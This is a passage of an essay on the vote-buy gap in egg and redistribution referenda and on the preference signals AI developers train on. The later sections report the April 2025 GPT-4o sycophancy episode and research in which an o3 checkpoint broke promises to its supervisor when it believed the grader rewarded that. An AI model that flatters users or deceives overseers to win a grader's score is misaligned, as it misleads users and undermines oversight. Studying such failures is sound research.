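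Ten years after the first vote, Californians went further and passed Proposition 12 of 2018 with about 63% of the vote. It banned the sale of eggs from caged hens from 2022 and set minimum space requirements for pigs and calves. At the time of the vote, only 14% of the eggs Californians consumed were cage-free, according to *Animal Welfare Ballot Initiatives and the Vote-Buy Gap* (Vukina, Oh and Moschini, 2025). *Essays on the Economics of Animal Welfare* (Woolley, 2026) puts the share at 25%, with another 5% for pasture-raised and similar eggs. Both studies used supermarket scanner data but classified the eggs differently.

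People who never buy eggs can't account for the gap. WATTAgNet's *Do voters know the increased cost of cage-free eggs?* cites American Egg Board research that found 94% of American households buy them. Even if everyone who bought no eggs and everyone who bought cage-free or better ones voted yes, Woolley's figures imply that about 30 of the 63 percentage points would still have to come from people who bought eggs from caged hens.

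The same pattern appears with other products. Vukina and colleagues describe a 1976 referendum in Michigan in which 64% voted to require deposits on drinks containers, although less than 15% of the beer containers people bought were returnable. Like Sagoff, many people bought disposable bottles and wanted them banned. But the gap doesn't always appear. In a Swedish study of genetically modified food, people were no more eager to ban it than to avoid it themselves.

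### What the hens were worth in the shop and at the polls

Vukina and colleagues explain the gap with a model in which animal welfare is a public good. Suppose that every dozen eggs from caged hens, whoever eats them, bothers a shopper as much as losing *λ* dollars. In their data, cage-free eggs cost an average of $1.37 more per dozen than ordinary ones. In the shop she can replace only her own dozen, so she pays the extra if *λ* is greater than $1.37. A ban would cost her the same $1.37 but would also replace the eggs of the *N* other people who buy ordinary ones, so she votes for it if *λ* × (*N* + 1) is greater than $1.37. If *N* is a million, *λ* has to be only slightly more than a ten-thousandth of a cent.

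In this model, practically everyone who cares about hens at all votes for the ban, while only those who care a great deal buy cage-free eggs. The model reproduces the Californian averages if 38% of people don't care about hens and the concern of the other 62% is spread evenly from zero to $1.81 a dozen. All 62% then vote yes, but only 15% of the population cares enough to pay the extra $1.37. An agent that learned its principal had voted yes could infer that she was in the 62%, but almost nothing about how much she cared.

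The model assumes that a person minds a million caged hens a million times as much as one. In surveys, people said they would pay about the same to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000, which gives reason to doubt this assumption. If the shopper mostly pictures one caged hen, replacing everyone's eggs may not be worth much more to her than replacing her own, and the model explains less of the gap.

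Vukina and colleagues compared votes with egg sales in 18,837 precincts, the small districts in which California counts votes. The gap between the two averaged 47 percentage points. It was wider where cage-free eggs cost more relative to ordinary ones, and narrower where more voters had registered with right-leaning parties. The researchers assumed these voters cared less about hens. Party registration mattered far more than price: an increase of one standard deviation, a typical difference between precincts, changed the gap by about 11 points for registration and about 1 point for price.

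Both results fit the model, but they also fit other explanations. For example, a higher price discourages people from buying cage-free eggs whatever their reasons for voting. The model's most distinctive prediction is that the gap grows with the number of people the ban covers, and a single statewide vote can't test that.

Woolley used two ideas from economic theory to estimate how much Californians valued the hens in each setting. In a Nash equilibrium, everyone does the best they can for themselves, given what everyone else is doing. Shoppers are in roughly this position, since they can't change what other people buy. The extra a shopper will pay for cage-free eggs therefore reflects the eggs' taste, their apparent quality and any satisfaction she gets from her own small contribution. In a Lindahl equilibrium, people pay for a public good together, and each person's share of the cost matches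 what the good is worth to them. Woolley treats votes as evidence of this collective kind of value, which is what a person would pay for a result if everyone else had to pay too. The vote on Proposition 12 fits this model only loosely, because the measure did not adjust anyone's grocery bill to how much they cared about hens.

Woolley used supermarket sales to estimate the private value, meaning what shoppers in each ZIP code would pay for a cage-free label. The median was 11 cents a dozen, while the label added an average of $1.06 to the price. A typical buyer of ordinary eggs buys about 25 dozen a year, so she would lose roughly $23 a year if the law made her switch.

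Woolley then compared precincts, and at first support for the law seemed unrelated to the size of this loss. But cage-free eggs may cost more in places where more people want them, and those people also vote yes, which would hide any effect of cost. Woolley therefore used only the price differences that came from how supermarket chains stocked their other stores. In this comparison, each extra dollar of yearly cost reduced the yes vote among buyers of ordinary eggs by about 1.6 percentage points.

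Woolley calculated from how votes responded to cost that the law was worth about $20 a year to the median voter, of which $17 was for the public good and $2.60 for the eggs themselves. The model implies that 64% of Californians expected to gain from the law on balance. That is very close to the actual vote, but it only weakly confirms the model because Woolley had fitted it to the same votes.

Spread over 25 dozen eggs, $20 a year comes to 80 cents a dozen. The typical Californian revealed a preference worth 11 cents a dozen in the shop and 80 cents at the polls. She wasn't necessarily confused or insincere either time. An agent that buys her groceries should use the 11 cents, and one that advises her on a ballot measure should use the 80. A developer who tells an agent only to follow revealed preferences hasn't told it which number to use.

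### Voting on cookies

The Californian data can't show whether the people who voted yes were thinking about a public good. *An experiment on the vote-buy gap with application to cage-free eggs* (Paul, Lusk and colleagues, 2019) tested this and several rival explanations in a laboratory, with real food and real money. Lusk's *Why don't we vote like we shop?* describes the procedure. Participants could buy a cookie made with cage-free eggs, a cheaper cookie made with ordinary eggs, a snack without animal products, or nothing. They then voted, in groups of about five or about fifty, on whether to ban the cheaper cookie for their group. If the ban passed, they chose again from what was left.

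One rival explanation was expressive voting, in which people vote to show what they stand for because one vote is unlikely to change the result. If that causes the gap, it should be wider in large groups, where each vote matters less. The public-good explanation also predicts this, because a ban in a larger group affects more hens.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What the experiment found |
|---|---|---|
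| Non-buyers | The yes votes come from people who don't buy the product | About 80% of those who chose a snack with caged eggs voted for the ban |
| Ignorance | Clear information about the eggs closes the gap | Some support, but a gap of 15 to 20 points remained |
| Public good | A wider gap in large groups | A wider gap in small groups |
| Expressive voting | A wider gap in large groups | A wider gap in small groups |

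The experiment is better evidence against expressive voting than against the public-good explanation. If each of the others is equally likely to vote yes or no, a person has a 38% chance of casting the deciding vote in a group of five and an 11% chance in a group of 51. People who vote yes only because their vote won't count should therefore be less willing to do so in the smaller group. But fifty cookies contain only a few eggs, compared with the twelve billion that California consumes each year, so someone who cares about hens has little reason to think that a ban for fifty people is much better than a ban for five.

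Ignorance seems to explain part of the gap. Lusk (2010), in *The effect of proposition 2 on the demand for eggs in California*, found that demand for cage-free and organic eggs in San Francisco and Oakland rose in the months before the first vote and responded to news articles about the measure. Some shoppers had presumably not known how farms kept the hens. An AI agent that reads every label for its principal could remove this part of the gap by telling her how the hens were kept.

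After the ban passed, between 22% and 43% of the people who had previously bought a cookie, depending on the version of the experiment, bought nothing rather than the more expensive cage-free cookie. An agent that treated a yes vote as an order for cage-free cookies would have wasted these people's money.

Lusk concludes that the gap is real but that nobody has a good explanation for it. If every other explanation fails, the remaining one is that people have different preferences in the two settings and are more public-minded when they vote. This is close to Sagoff's distinction between the consumer and the citizen. If this explanation is right, an agent can't get from 11 cents to 80 cents just by adjusting for how many hens each choice affects.

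### People who would rather be taxed than donate

The public-good argument applies to poverty as well as to hens. Friedman, who opposed big government, accepted it in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) as a justification for government action against poverty. He gave free-riding as a reason private charity may be insufficient. People might all be willing to contribute "provided everyone else did", but unwilling to give as much without that assurance. Social pressure can provide the assurance in a small community, but Friedman thought this much harder in a large, impersonal society.

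Hochman and Rodgers (1969), in *Pareto Optimal Redistribution*, turned this into a formal theory. In their example, Mutt earns $10,000 a year, Jeff earns $3,000, and Mutt is happier when Jeff has more. Up to a point, moving money from Mutt to Jeff makes both better off, so economists can recommend the transfer without deciding whose happiness matters more. With only two people, Mutt would probably just give Jeff the money. With many Mutts, each may free-ride on the others' giving, so a tax may be the only way for them all to get what they want. According to *The Hardest of All the Problems*, a history of the theory, the economist James Buchanan at first made an even broader case for redistribution along these lines, but had largely rejected the idea by the mid-1970s.

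Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who helped pioneer training models on human feedback, calls this kind of redistribution a moral public good, meaning a public good that people value for moral reasons. He imagines a kingdom with a thousand nobles and a million peasants. Each noble earns 10,000 times as much as a peasant, and cares as much about himself as about all the peasants combined. Well-being rises with the logarithm of income, so a dollar does 10,000 times as much good for a peasant as for a noble.

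A noble cares about a million peasants combined as much as he cares about himself, so he gives each peasant's well-being a millionth of the weight he gives his own. A dollar that reaches a peasant is therefore worth 10,000 ÷ 1,000,000 of a dollar to the noble, or one cent.

| What happens | The noble pays | The peasants receive | What that is worth to the noble |
|---|---|---|---|
| He donates alone | $1 | $1 | $0.01 |
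| A tax makes every noble pay | $1 | $1,000 | $10 |

Every noble votes for the tax, though none donates. The case for the tax weakens as the nobles get poorer and the peasants richer. With these numbers, the nobles would most prefer a tax rate of about 45%, and at 90% they would be barely better off than with no tax.

An observer who saw only the nobles' accounts could infer that each noble gives a peasant less than a ten-thousandth of the weight he gives himself. From the votes alone, the observer could infer only that the weight is more than a ten-millionth. Both inferences are correct, and the two limits differ by a factor of a thousand because a thousand nobles pay the tax. For the ten million households in the earlier example, the limits would differ by a factor of ten million. So the more people a vote binds, the less it shows about how much any of them cares, and the agent can't learn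 from the household's vote for the tax how much more to donate.

Real voters only partly match the nobles. Vukina and colleagues cite an internet survey in which close to 20% of people would vote for a law to deal with a problem but would not donate to the cause themselves. The theory also seems to be wrong about foreign aid. It predicts that voters in larger countries will want to give a larger share of national income, because each taxpayer's dollar brings in more dollars from fellow citizens. Yet the four countries that exceeded the United Nations' aid target in 2025 all have small populations. Differences in how much people care, or in national politics, must outweigh any effect of population size.

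Friedman also saw that a vote for redistribution could have little to do with concern for the poor. He worried that a system in which most people tax themselves to help an unfortunate minority could become one in which a majority taxes an unwilling minority for its own benefit. Some support for taxing millionaires, for example, may come from people who never expect to pay the tax.

A private agent can't levy a tax, but agents acting for many principals could arrange for each principal to pay only if the others do. Forethought has modelled what such coordinated spending might achieve.

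### Leaving something for the next group

People who make sacrifices for future generations cannot expect repayment. Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014), in *Cooperating with the future*, designed a game to study this problem. Five players, called a generation, share a pool of 100 units that they can convert into earnings. Each may take up to 20. If together they take no more than 50, the pool refills for the next five players. If they take more, the pool is not refilled and every later generation gets nothing. After each generation there is an 80% chance of another.

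When the players chose individually, 68% took no more than their fair share of 10 units, but the pools still collapsed. Of the 18 games that continued to a second generation, only four still had a pool. Two pools lasted to the third generation and none to the fourth.

In other games, each of the five players proposed an amount, and everyone received the median (middle) proposal. All 20 pools survived to the end of these games. A purely selfish group would have voted to take everything, since none of its members gained from leaving anything behind.

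To see why the rule made such a difference, suppose that people who take a fair share take exactly 10 units and the rest take 20. Without a vote, one greedy player is enough to destroy the pool, so it survives only if all five are moderate. If 68% of players are moderate, the chance of that is 0.68⁵, or about 15%. With the median rule, the pool survives if at least three of the five are moderate, and the chance of that is 81%. Voting also made people more moderate, with 88% proposing a fair share, perhaps because they no longer had to worry that someone else would take what they left. That raises the pool's chance of survival to nearly 99%.

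An AI that looked only at the empty pools would have concluded that these players didn't care about the next generation, though two-thirds of them had left it a fair share. It could make the same mistake about a depleted fishery or a warming climate, because a group's effect on the future can reflect its least careful members much more than its typical ones.

The vote rarely preserved the shared pool unless it bound everyone. Hauser and colleagues also ran a version in which three players followed the median of their three proposals while the other two took as much as they liked. In simulations based on the players' decisions, only 1.5% of these pools lasted 15 generations, compared with 84% when the vote bound all five. An agreement among the more considerate owners of AI agents could fail in the same way if everyone else's agents were free to take the rest.

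The next generation in the game was made up of living people who would play soon afterwards, and each player had to give up at most 10 units to leave them a full pool. People in 2300 are much further away, and helping them would take a larger sacrifice. Outside the laboratory, Hauser and colleagues found that more democratic countries have more sustainable energy policies, even after allowing for income, education and corruption. This is a correlation across 128 countries that also differ in many other ways.

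### What a vote costs the voter

In a group of five, a player who votes for restraint has a good chance of lowering her own earnings, but a Californian who votes for more expensive eggs has almost no chance of affecting what she pays, because more than 11 million people vote. Suppose the egg law would leave a woman $20 a year worse off, even after counting the value she places on the hens' welfare, and that she has a one in ten million chance of deciding the result. Voting yes then costs her an expected $0.000002. If she gets even a cent's worth of satisfaction from voting kindly, she will vote for a law that she would reject if the decision were hers alone. The economists and philosophers who developed the theory of expressive voting concluded that large electorates can easily approve policies that most of their members don't want.

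Marking the ballot takes almost no effort either. Woolley found that about 95% of the people who voted for governor in 2018 also voted on Proposition 12, which was on the same ballot.

As with consequential surveys, though, even a tiny chance of affecting the result gives a voter who cares only about results a reason to choose the outcome she wants. The objection holds only if she also enjoys voting yes enough to ignore her grocery bill. Woolley's results suggest that many Californians did consider their bills, since support was lower where the law would raise costs more for buyers of ordinary eggs. This is the best evidence that the votes were more than gestures, although it depends on Woolley's assumption that a supermarket chain's stocking habits affect local votes only through prices.

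California's history is also evidence against the idea that people vote yes because they don't expect to pay. Malone and Lusk estimate that Californians paid $0.48 to $1.08 more per dozen eggs after Proposition 2 took effect, though other studies found smaller increases. By the time Californians voted on Proposition 12, a stricter law, they had been paying the higher prices for more than three years, and the official voter guide warned of a further rise. They approved it by almost the same margin as the first law, though some may never have connected the price of eggs with the earlier vote.

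## Developers' records: which preferences AI systems are trained on

The companies that build AI assistants train them mostly on judgements of their answers, rather than on surveys, donations or votes, which contain evidence of what people want for others. A person or another AI judges how good an answer is, and training makes the model more likely to give answers that are rated well. How an agent treats a household that gives $300 but thinks it should give $5,000 will depend partly on who judges the answers and what they look for.

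### Example answers and comparisons

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. At that stage it can imitate very different characters, but it doesn't reliably do what a user asks. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) outlines how the company turns such a model into an assistant. The table lists the usual steps in more detail and classifies the training signal at each one.

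| Step | What the developer uses | Kind of preference | Whose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers | Good answers for the model to imitate | Stated | Writers following the developer's instructions |
| Comparisons | Which of two answers a rater picks | Stated, though it looks like a choice | Raters |
| Reward model | A score that predicts the raters' picks | Stated, pooled across raters | Raters as a group |
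| Reinforcement learning | Scores for the model's own answers | Whatever the scores measure | Whoever supplied the scores |
| Grading by AI | How well an answer follows written rules | Stated by the developer; idealised only if the rules capture what users would want on reflection | The developer |
| Live tests | Ratings and patterns of use | Stated (ratings) and revealed (use) | Users |

People or existing models write the example answers that a new model is trained on. If the examples of financial advice cover debts, savings and holidays but never charity, the model will learn to leave charity out when a user asks what to do with a $5,000 bonus. This can happen even if the writers have no view about the poor and are only writing what a helpful adviser normally says.

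Raters compare two or more answers to the same request and mark which is better. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's early use of this method. About 40 contractors wrote and ranked answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and pairs of them agreed on about 73% of comparisons. Later work, such as the PRISM study of people in 75 countries, suggests that other raters might have ranked the answers differently.

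A rater's pick resembles a revealed preference in that she chooses one option over another, but it doesn't show what she would give up to get it. She gets the same pay whichever answer she picks, and nobody follows the advice. Suppose answer A to the bonus question recommends paying off a credit card, and answer B also suggests giving $500 to a malaria charity. She can pick B without donating anything, and she might pick A only because she found B preachy.

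The rater doesn't have to imagine giving up anything, whereas even the unpaid players in the dictator game had to imagine giving up £5. A developer could therefore collect a million comparisons like hers and still not know what any rater would sacrifice for others. The comparisons do show which answer she thinks is better, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are probably right to treat that as a judgement about good assistance more than a wish of her own.

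### Turning comparisons into a score

Training needs far more ratings than people can supply, so the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict them. The reward model gives every answer a score. Most developers link scores to picks with a formula named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If two answers score *a* and *b*, the probability that a rater prefers the first is

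1 / (1 + e^(−(*a* − *b*)))

Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. If 80 out of 100 raters prefer answer A to answer B, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is ln(80/20), or about 1.39. If they split evenly, the gap is zero. This method makes the same assumption about choice that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise, and it fixes the raters' reliability in advance.

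The gap between a reward model's scores for two answers depends on how consistently raters prefer one to the other, which can have little to do with how much is at stake. If 99% of raters prefer an answer without spelling mistakes to the same answer with them, the gap is ln(99/1), or about 4.6. If 60% prefer an answer that warns a gardener that a pesticide will kill the neighbour's bees, while 40% find the warning tiresome, the gap is ln(60/40), or about 0.41. The gap for correct spelling is about eleven times as large as the gap for the warning, even if no rater thinks spelling matters more than the bees.

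In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to many requests, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. These scores are a reward signal, which is any score that training pushes a model to raise. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the model from changing too much from its original version. With the standard penalty, the odds that a fully trained model gives answer A instead of answer B are the original odds multiplied by e^((*a* − *b*)/*k*), where *a* and *b* are the scores of the two answers and *k* is the strength of the penalty.

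Eighty raters preferred A and 20 preferred B. If the model starts out equally likely to give either answer, a *k* of 1 leads it to give A 80% of the time, in line with the raters. A *k* of 0.2 makes the odds 1,024 to 1 in favor of A. Users might therefore almost never see a suggestion to give some of the bonus away, even if a fifth of raters like it.

### Grading by AI and testing on users

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so developers also use AI models to grade answers against written rules. People sometimes deliberate at length over these rules, which makes the rules look like idealised preferences, but most of those people work for the developer. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer without using anyone's preferences.

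Developers also have to decide how much each signal counts. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2022) wrote 23 rules for a chatbot called Sparrow in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*. They asked raters which answers they preferred and, separately, whether an answer broke a particular rule. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues at Meta (2023) trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. They used the safety score when a request was potentially unsafe or an answer scored low enough on safety, and otherwise used only the helpfulness score. Consideration for people outside the conversation can therefore rule out some answers, but the remaining answers are ranked by how helpful they are to the user.

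The last step before release is an A/B test, in which a small share of users get the new model and the developer compares their reactions with everyone else's. OpenAI says it looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. The patterns of use are the clearest revealed preferences in the process, because people spend time on a chatbot that they could spend on something else. They show what users want from a chatbot, but not, for example, how much those users care about strangers.

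### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described in unusual detail how it went wrong by relying on signals from users. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, with several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new signal based on them probably made the problem worse.

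Giving user ratings more weight can change which answer wins. In a made-up example, the main signal scores an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score the honest answer 0.3 and the flattering one 0.8. The honest answer wins by 0.86 to 0.64 if user ratings make up 20% of the total, but the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.65 if they make up 50%. OpenAI did not publish its real weights, and it called its explanation an early assessment.

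OpenAI's usual pre-release checks didn't stop the update. Its evaluations on fixed sets of questions generally looked good, and A/B tests suggested that users liked the new model. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the release process included no test for it. Some expert testers, who spend hours talking to each new model, reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None explicitly named sycophancy, and several were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI chose to go by its users' reactions rather than its testers' impressions, and released the update.

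The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. As well as flattering people, the new model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to let behaviour problems block a release even when the A/B tests look good. It also began adding tests for sycophancy.

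The case is good evidence against relying on either stated or revealed preferences collected in the moment. A thumbs-up shows what a user thinks of an answer just after reading it, and usage during a short test shows whether they come back. A user can rate an agreeable chatbot highly and keep using it, yet wish on reflection that it had disagreed. The testers' vague unease was a better guide, perhaps because their job was to think about how the model ought to behave.

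OpenAI found this mistake within days, helped by feedback from the people it affected. But if a chatbot encourages a man's anger at his sister, he may give the response a thumbs-up, and his sister cannot rate it.

### What OpenAI's written rules say about other people

A model specification is a developer's written statement of how its models should behave. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec and is revised often, most recently on 18 August 2026. The provisions below come from the October 2025 edition. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe the two updates since then as mainly adding protections for teenagers, new guidance on false premises and a section on the model's capabilities and limits, along with minor edits. The notes list no change to how models should treat users' aims, animals or future people.

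OpenAI's Model Spec gives the most authority to the company's fixed rules, then to the instructions of developers who build products on the model, then to those of users. OpenAI (2025) tells its models to use context and the user's history to work out what the user means, rather than rely on the literal wording alone. The main standard is therefore stated preferences, as the model interprets them, with past behaviour as supporting evidence.

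OpenAI's models may not add aims of their own. They may not enforce law or morality, and they may not act directly to benefit humanity unless someone instructs them to. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, but that it does not want its models to pursue that goal on their own. If OpenAI trained models to obey only the instructions it thought good for society, it would be judging moral questions for everyone who uses them. A model that follows these rules is close to a principal-faithful AI, limited by OpenAI's fixed rules.

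OpenAI says its models should assume, unless there is evidence to the contrary, that users have a "weak preference" for being kind, seeking the truth, fulfilling their own potential and seeing humanity flourish. This assumption applies only when instructions are ambiguous and can never override them. OpenAI doesn't specify how weak the preference is. For a household earning $100,000 a year, being willing to spend either $300 or $5,000 on humanity's flourishing could count as a weak preference.

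Idealised preferences matter when a request seems to conflict with a user's long-term goals. In one of OpenAI's examples, someone who wants to quit her job the next day asks for a resignation letter. She has previously said that saving for a home and having a stable income are top priorities, so the model mentions the conflict before drafting the letter and leaves the decision to her once she understands the concern. By default, models should assume that users' long-term goals include learning, self-improvement and finding the truth. Generosity is not on that list, so a user would probably have to bring it up first.

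An agent that followed these rules would not raise the household's donations to $5,000 on its own initiative. The Model Spec requires agents to work within an agreed scope, including limits on cost, and to ask before going beyond it, even if the extra step seems to benefit the user. If members of the household had told the agent they ought to give $5,000, the agent could point out the gap between that statement and the $300. If they had said so only to a survey company, the agent might never mention the gap.

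OpenAI also says it intends to train its models for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". A developer can't tell whether time on a site is beneficial by measuring how long people stay, so it needs a standard besides revealed preference, such as what users say afterwards or what they would endorse on reflection.

### Harm to strangers, animals and future people

Third parties have a stronger claim to protection from harm than to help. OpenAI's fixed rules forbid its models from helping with violence, weapons of mass destruction, mass surveillance and other illicit acts. Models must also protect people's privacy and creators' rights, whatever a user asks. An agent should prefer methods that cause little disruption to people who don't use it.

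Within those limits, the user's purposes come first. If someone asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, OpenAI wants the model to write it without first raising ethical objections. Smoking kills many people, but selling cigarettes is legal, and OpenAI treats lecturing the user as a mistake. The same would presumably apply to a plan for a factory farm, or for an investment that makes money now but harms people born in 2150.

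The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec contains no rule about animal welfare. In its most relevant example, a user asks whether it is better to adopt a dog or buy one from a breeder. The answer OpenAI approves of first says that adoption can save a life and reduce overpopulation, then gives the case for breeders. The answer it rejects recommends adoption mainly on ethical grounds, and OpenAI objects that its "overly moralistic tone" might put off people with good reasons to choose a breeder. A user can override this default by asking for advice that puts animals first. On basic human rights, models should say plainly that slavery and genocide are wrong, but OpenAI makes no such exception for anything people do to animals.

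The Model Spec has no separate rule for future people either. They benefit from its rules against catastrophic weapons, and "humanity" could include them, but OpenAI doesn't say whether it does. The Model Spec also sets no discount rate for weighing a benefit to a user now against harm to someone in two centuries. A model facing that choice would have to work from the user's instructions, and most users have never given instructions about future people.

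### What OpenAI asked the public

In 2025 OpenAI consulted people outside the company about these rules. It had already run pilot studies with around 1,000 people, according to its *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. For the larger exercise, described in *Collective alignment* (2025), it recruited just over 1,000 people living in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and others lived in countries including India, Kenya, Mexico and South Africa. Participants had to be able to read English, which ruled out most of the world's poorest people.

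Without reading the Model Spec, each participant reviewed 5 to 20 requests on subjects where people disagree about the right response, ranked four possible answers to each and explained their rankings. OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. On average, participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Agreement with the model was highest on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity, and lowest on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

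The 80% figure may overstate how much the public agrees with OpenAI's rules. The AI model had been trained on data about human preferences, which OpenAI says probably affected how it interpreted the rules. So it may have agreed with the participants partly because it had learned what people like. The Model Spec also leaves room for interpretation, and a different AI model might have ranked the answers differently.

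Where people and the AI model disagreed, researchers and AI systems drafted changes, and OpenAI's staff decided which to accept. They adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. According to OpenAI, the revision of 12 September 2025 clarified the language on the confidentiality of instructions and made several other improvements based on the consultation. The same revision added the rules on agents' scope and on not pursuing other objectives, but OpenAI doesn't attribute those to the public. OpenAI also didn't ask the participants whether the changes matched what they had meant.

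The consultation surveyed stated preferences, and OpenAI acknowledges that participants judged answers in isolation, without weighing one principle against another. Surveys about aid and animals have a similar limitation. OpenAI also notes that participants responded to particular requests without necessarily considering wider social effects, such as those of a model producing political persuasion for millions of people. It accepts that better methods would give people more context and time to deliberate, which would bring the results closer to idealised preferences.

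### Teaching a model the reasons

A published rule has no effect on a model until the model is trained to follow it. OpenAI gives several reasons why its released models don't fully match the Model Spec. Training may lag behind the latest edition, it may accidentally teach the wrong thing, and it can never cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in a new situation. OpenAI usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour it hopes to reach within about three months. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests that measure how well models follow the Spec.

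Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has studied how to teach principles so that they carry over to new situations. It sets out its principles in what it calls a constitution, a statement of how Claude should act and why. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of training on older Claude models. Training a model directly on cases that resembled one of their tests improved its results on that test but not on separate audits of its behaviour. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well also helped.

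These results matter for people who rarely appear in training. Few raters see a request that affects the welfare of someone in 2300, so a model's behaviour in such cases must come from something it learned elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues give some reason to think that principles, reasons and practice in giving advice carry over to new situations better than drilling on particular cases. But the fictional dilemmas tested only whether the model itself would misbehave, so a model could pass them all and still give inconsistent answers about how much of its user's money should go to strangers.

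Anthropic chose the principles, as OpenAI chose the Model Spec, so even a model that perfectly absorbed the reasons behind them would have learned the developer's considered view. If a user disagreed with that view, the assistant would follow her preferences only as far as the developer had decided it should.

### Models that learn to please the grader

A model can also learn to do whatever it believes will earn a high score, which is called reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards exactly what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model gives the same answers as one that aims to do what the developer intends, so their behaviour doesn't reveal the difference. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), who use the term in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to distinguish the two.

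Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two copies of a model, each on its own set of invented documents about what different parties prefer. In the first set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. In the second, these preferences were reversed. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. A model that follows the leadership's preferences should break the promise more often after training on the second set, and a reward-seeking model should do so more often after training on the first.

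They tested stages of a training run for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later model was mostly honest when it believed honesty would score well, and mostly dishonest when it believed the opposite. It often made this choice explicit in its written reasoning. The researchers also tested harmless choices of programming style, such as which quotation marks to use. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users and developers as training went on. The models' behaviour changed comparatively little when the conflict did not involve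 the grader.

The researchers changed the models' beliefs through training because a capable model may not believe a statement in the prompt. In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 read about a conflict between a grader and a user, concluded that it was in a test, and sided with the user. Siding with the user was right, but it is weak evidence of what the model would do if it didn't suspect a test. The same problem affects any published set of tests for a model specification, since a reward-seeking model has a strong incentive to do well on them.

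This is strong evidence that a model can learn a different standard from the one its developer intends, but it doesn't show how large the difference is in products people use. OpenAI gives its released models safety training that these versions lacked, the promise-breaking result comes from a single environment, and the strength of the trend varied between tasks. Still, reinforcement learning has become a larger part of model training, and Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to increase with it. They doubt that more varied training would remove it, because a model that correctly guesses what each new grader rewards will keep earning high scores.

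A reward-seeking agent would follow its best guess about what a grader would approve of, which might match the household's stated, revealed or idealised preferences, or none of them. A grader can easily check whether the agent wrote a courteous report saying that it had donated $300 to a good charity, but would find it much harder to check whether a poor family abroad was better off a year later. An agent trained this way would therefore have more reason to get the report right than the donation.

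## Experiments: whether AI learns people better from words or choices

No matter how well a developer trains an agent, it has to learn about the particular household it works for. The household can give it a written instruction or let it read a record of past choices. Researchers have started to compare the two, mostly for gambles, chatbot answers and news feeds, and much less for gifts to strangers.

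### Thirteen gambles and a written instruction

Ellis and Huang ran the most direct comparison. They had 267 Americans choose between two lotteries 13 times, then write an instruction telling an AI how to make such choices for them. Participants could look back at their choices as they wrote. Afterwards they made 13 new, similar choices.

For each person, the researchers set up two agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. One saw only the person's earlier choices, and the other saw only the person's instruction. People had a reason to write carefully, because an agent might pick the lottery that decided their bonus.

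The agent given the person's choices correctly predicted 74% of the new choices, the agent given the instruction predicted 71%, and an agent given no information about the person predicted 65%. The three-point difference between the first two is unlikely to be due to chance, but it amounts to less than half an extra correct prediction per 13 gambles.

Two past choices were enough to match the instruction's accuracy if they came from the harder pairs or from pairs designed to expose common inconsistencies. Two easy choices raised accuracy only to 68%, presumably because nearly everyone makes them the same way. A bank statement may have the same weakness because it can list thousands of purchases but hardly any decisions between helping oneself and helping a stranger.

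People's instructions fell short because of what they left out. When Claude wrote an instruction based on someone's 13 choices, a new agent that read only that instruction was right 73% of the time, about as often as the agent that had the choices. People's instructions averaged 239 characters, and Claude's averaged 1,546. An agent could therefore draft an instruction from its principal's past choices and ask her to correct it. The quality of the draft matters, though, since instructions written by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did no better than people's own.

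Choices helped most with people whose preferences are hard to put into a rule. Suppose a man prefers a guaranteed $30 to an 80% chance of $40. Dividing both chances by four gives him a choice between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $40. Under the standard theory of rational choice, he should still prefer the $30, but many people switch to the $40. The French economist Maurice Allais made such reversals famous.

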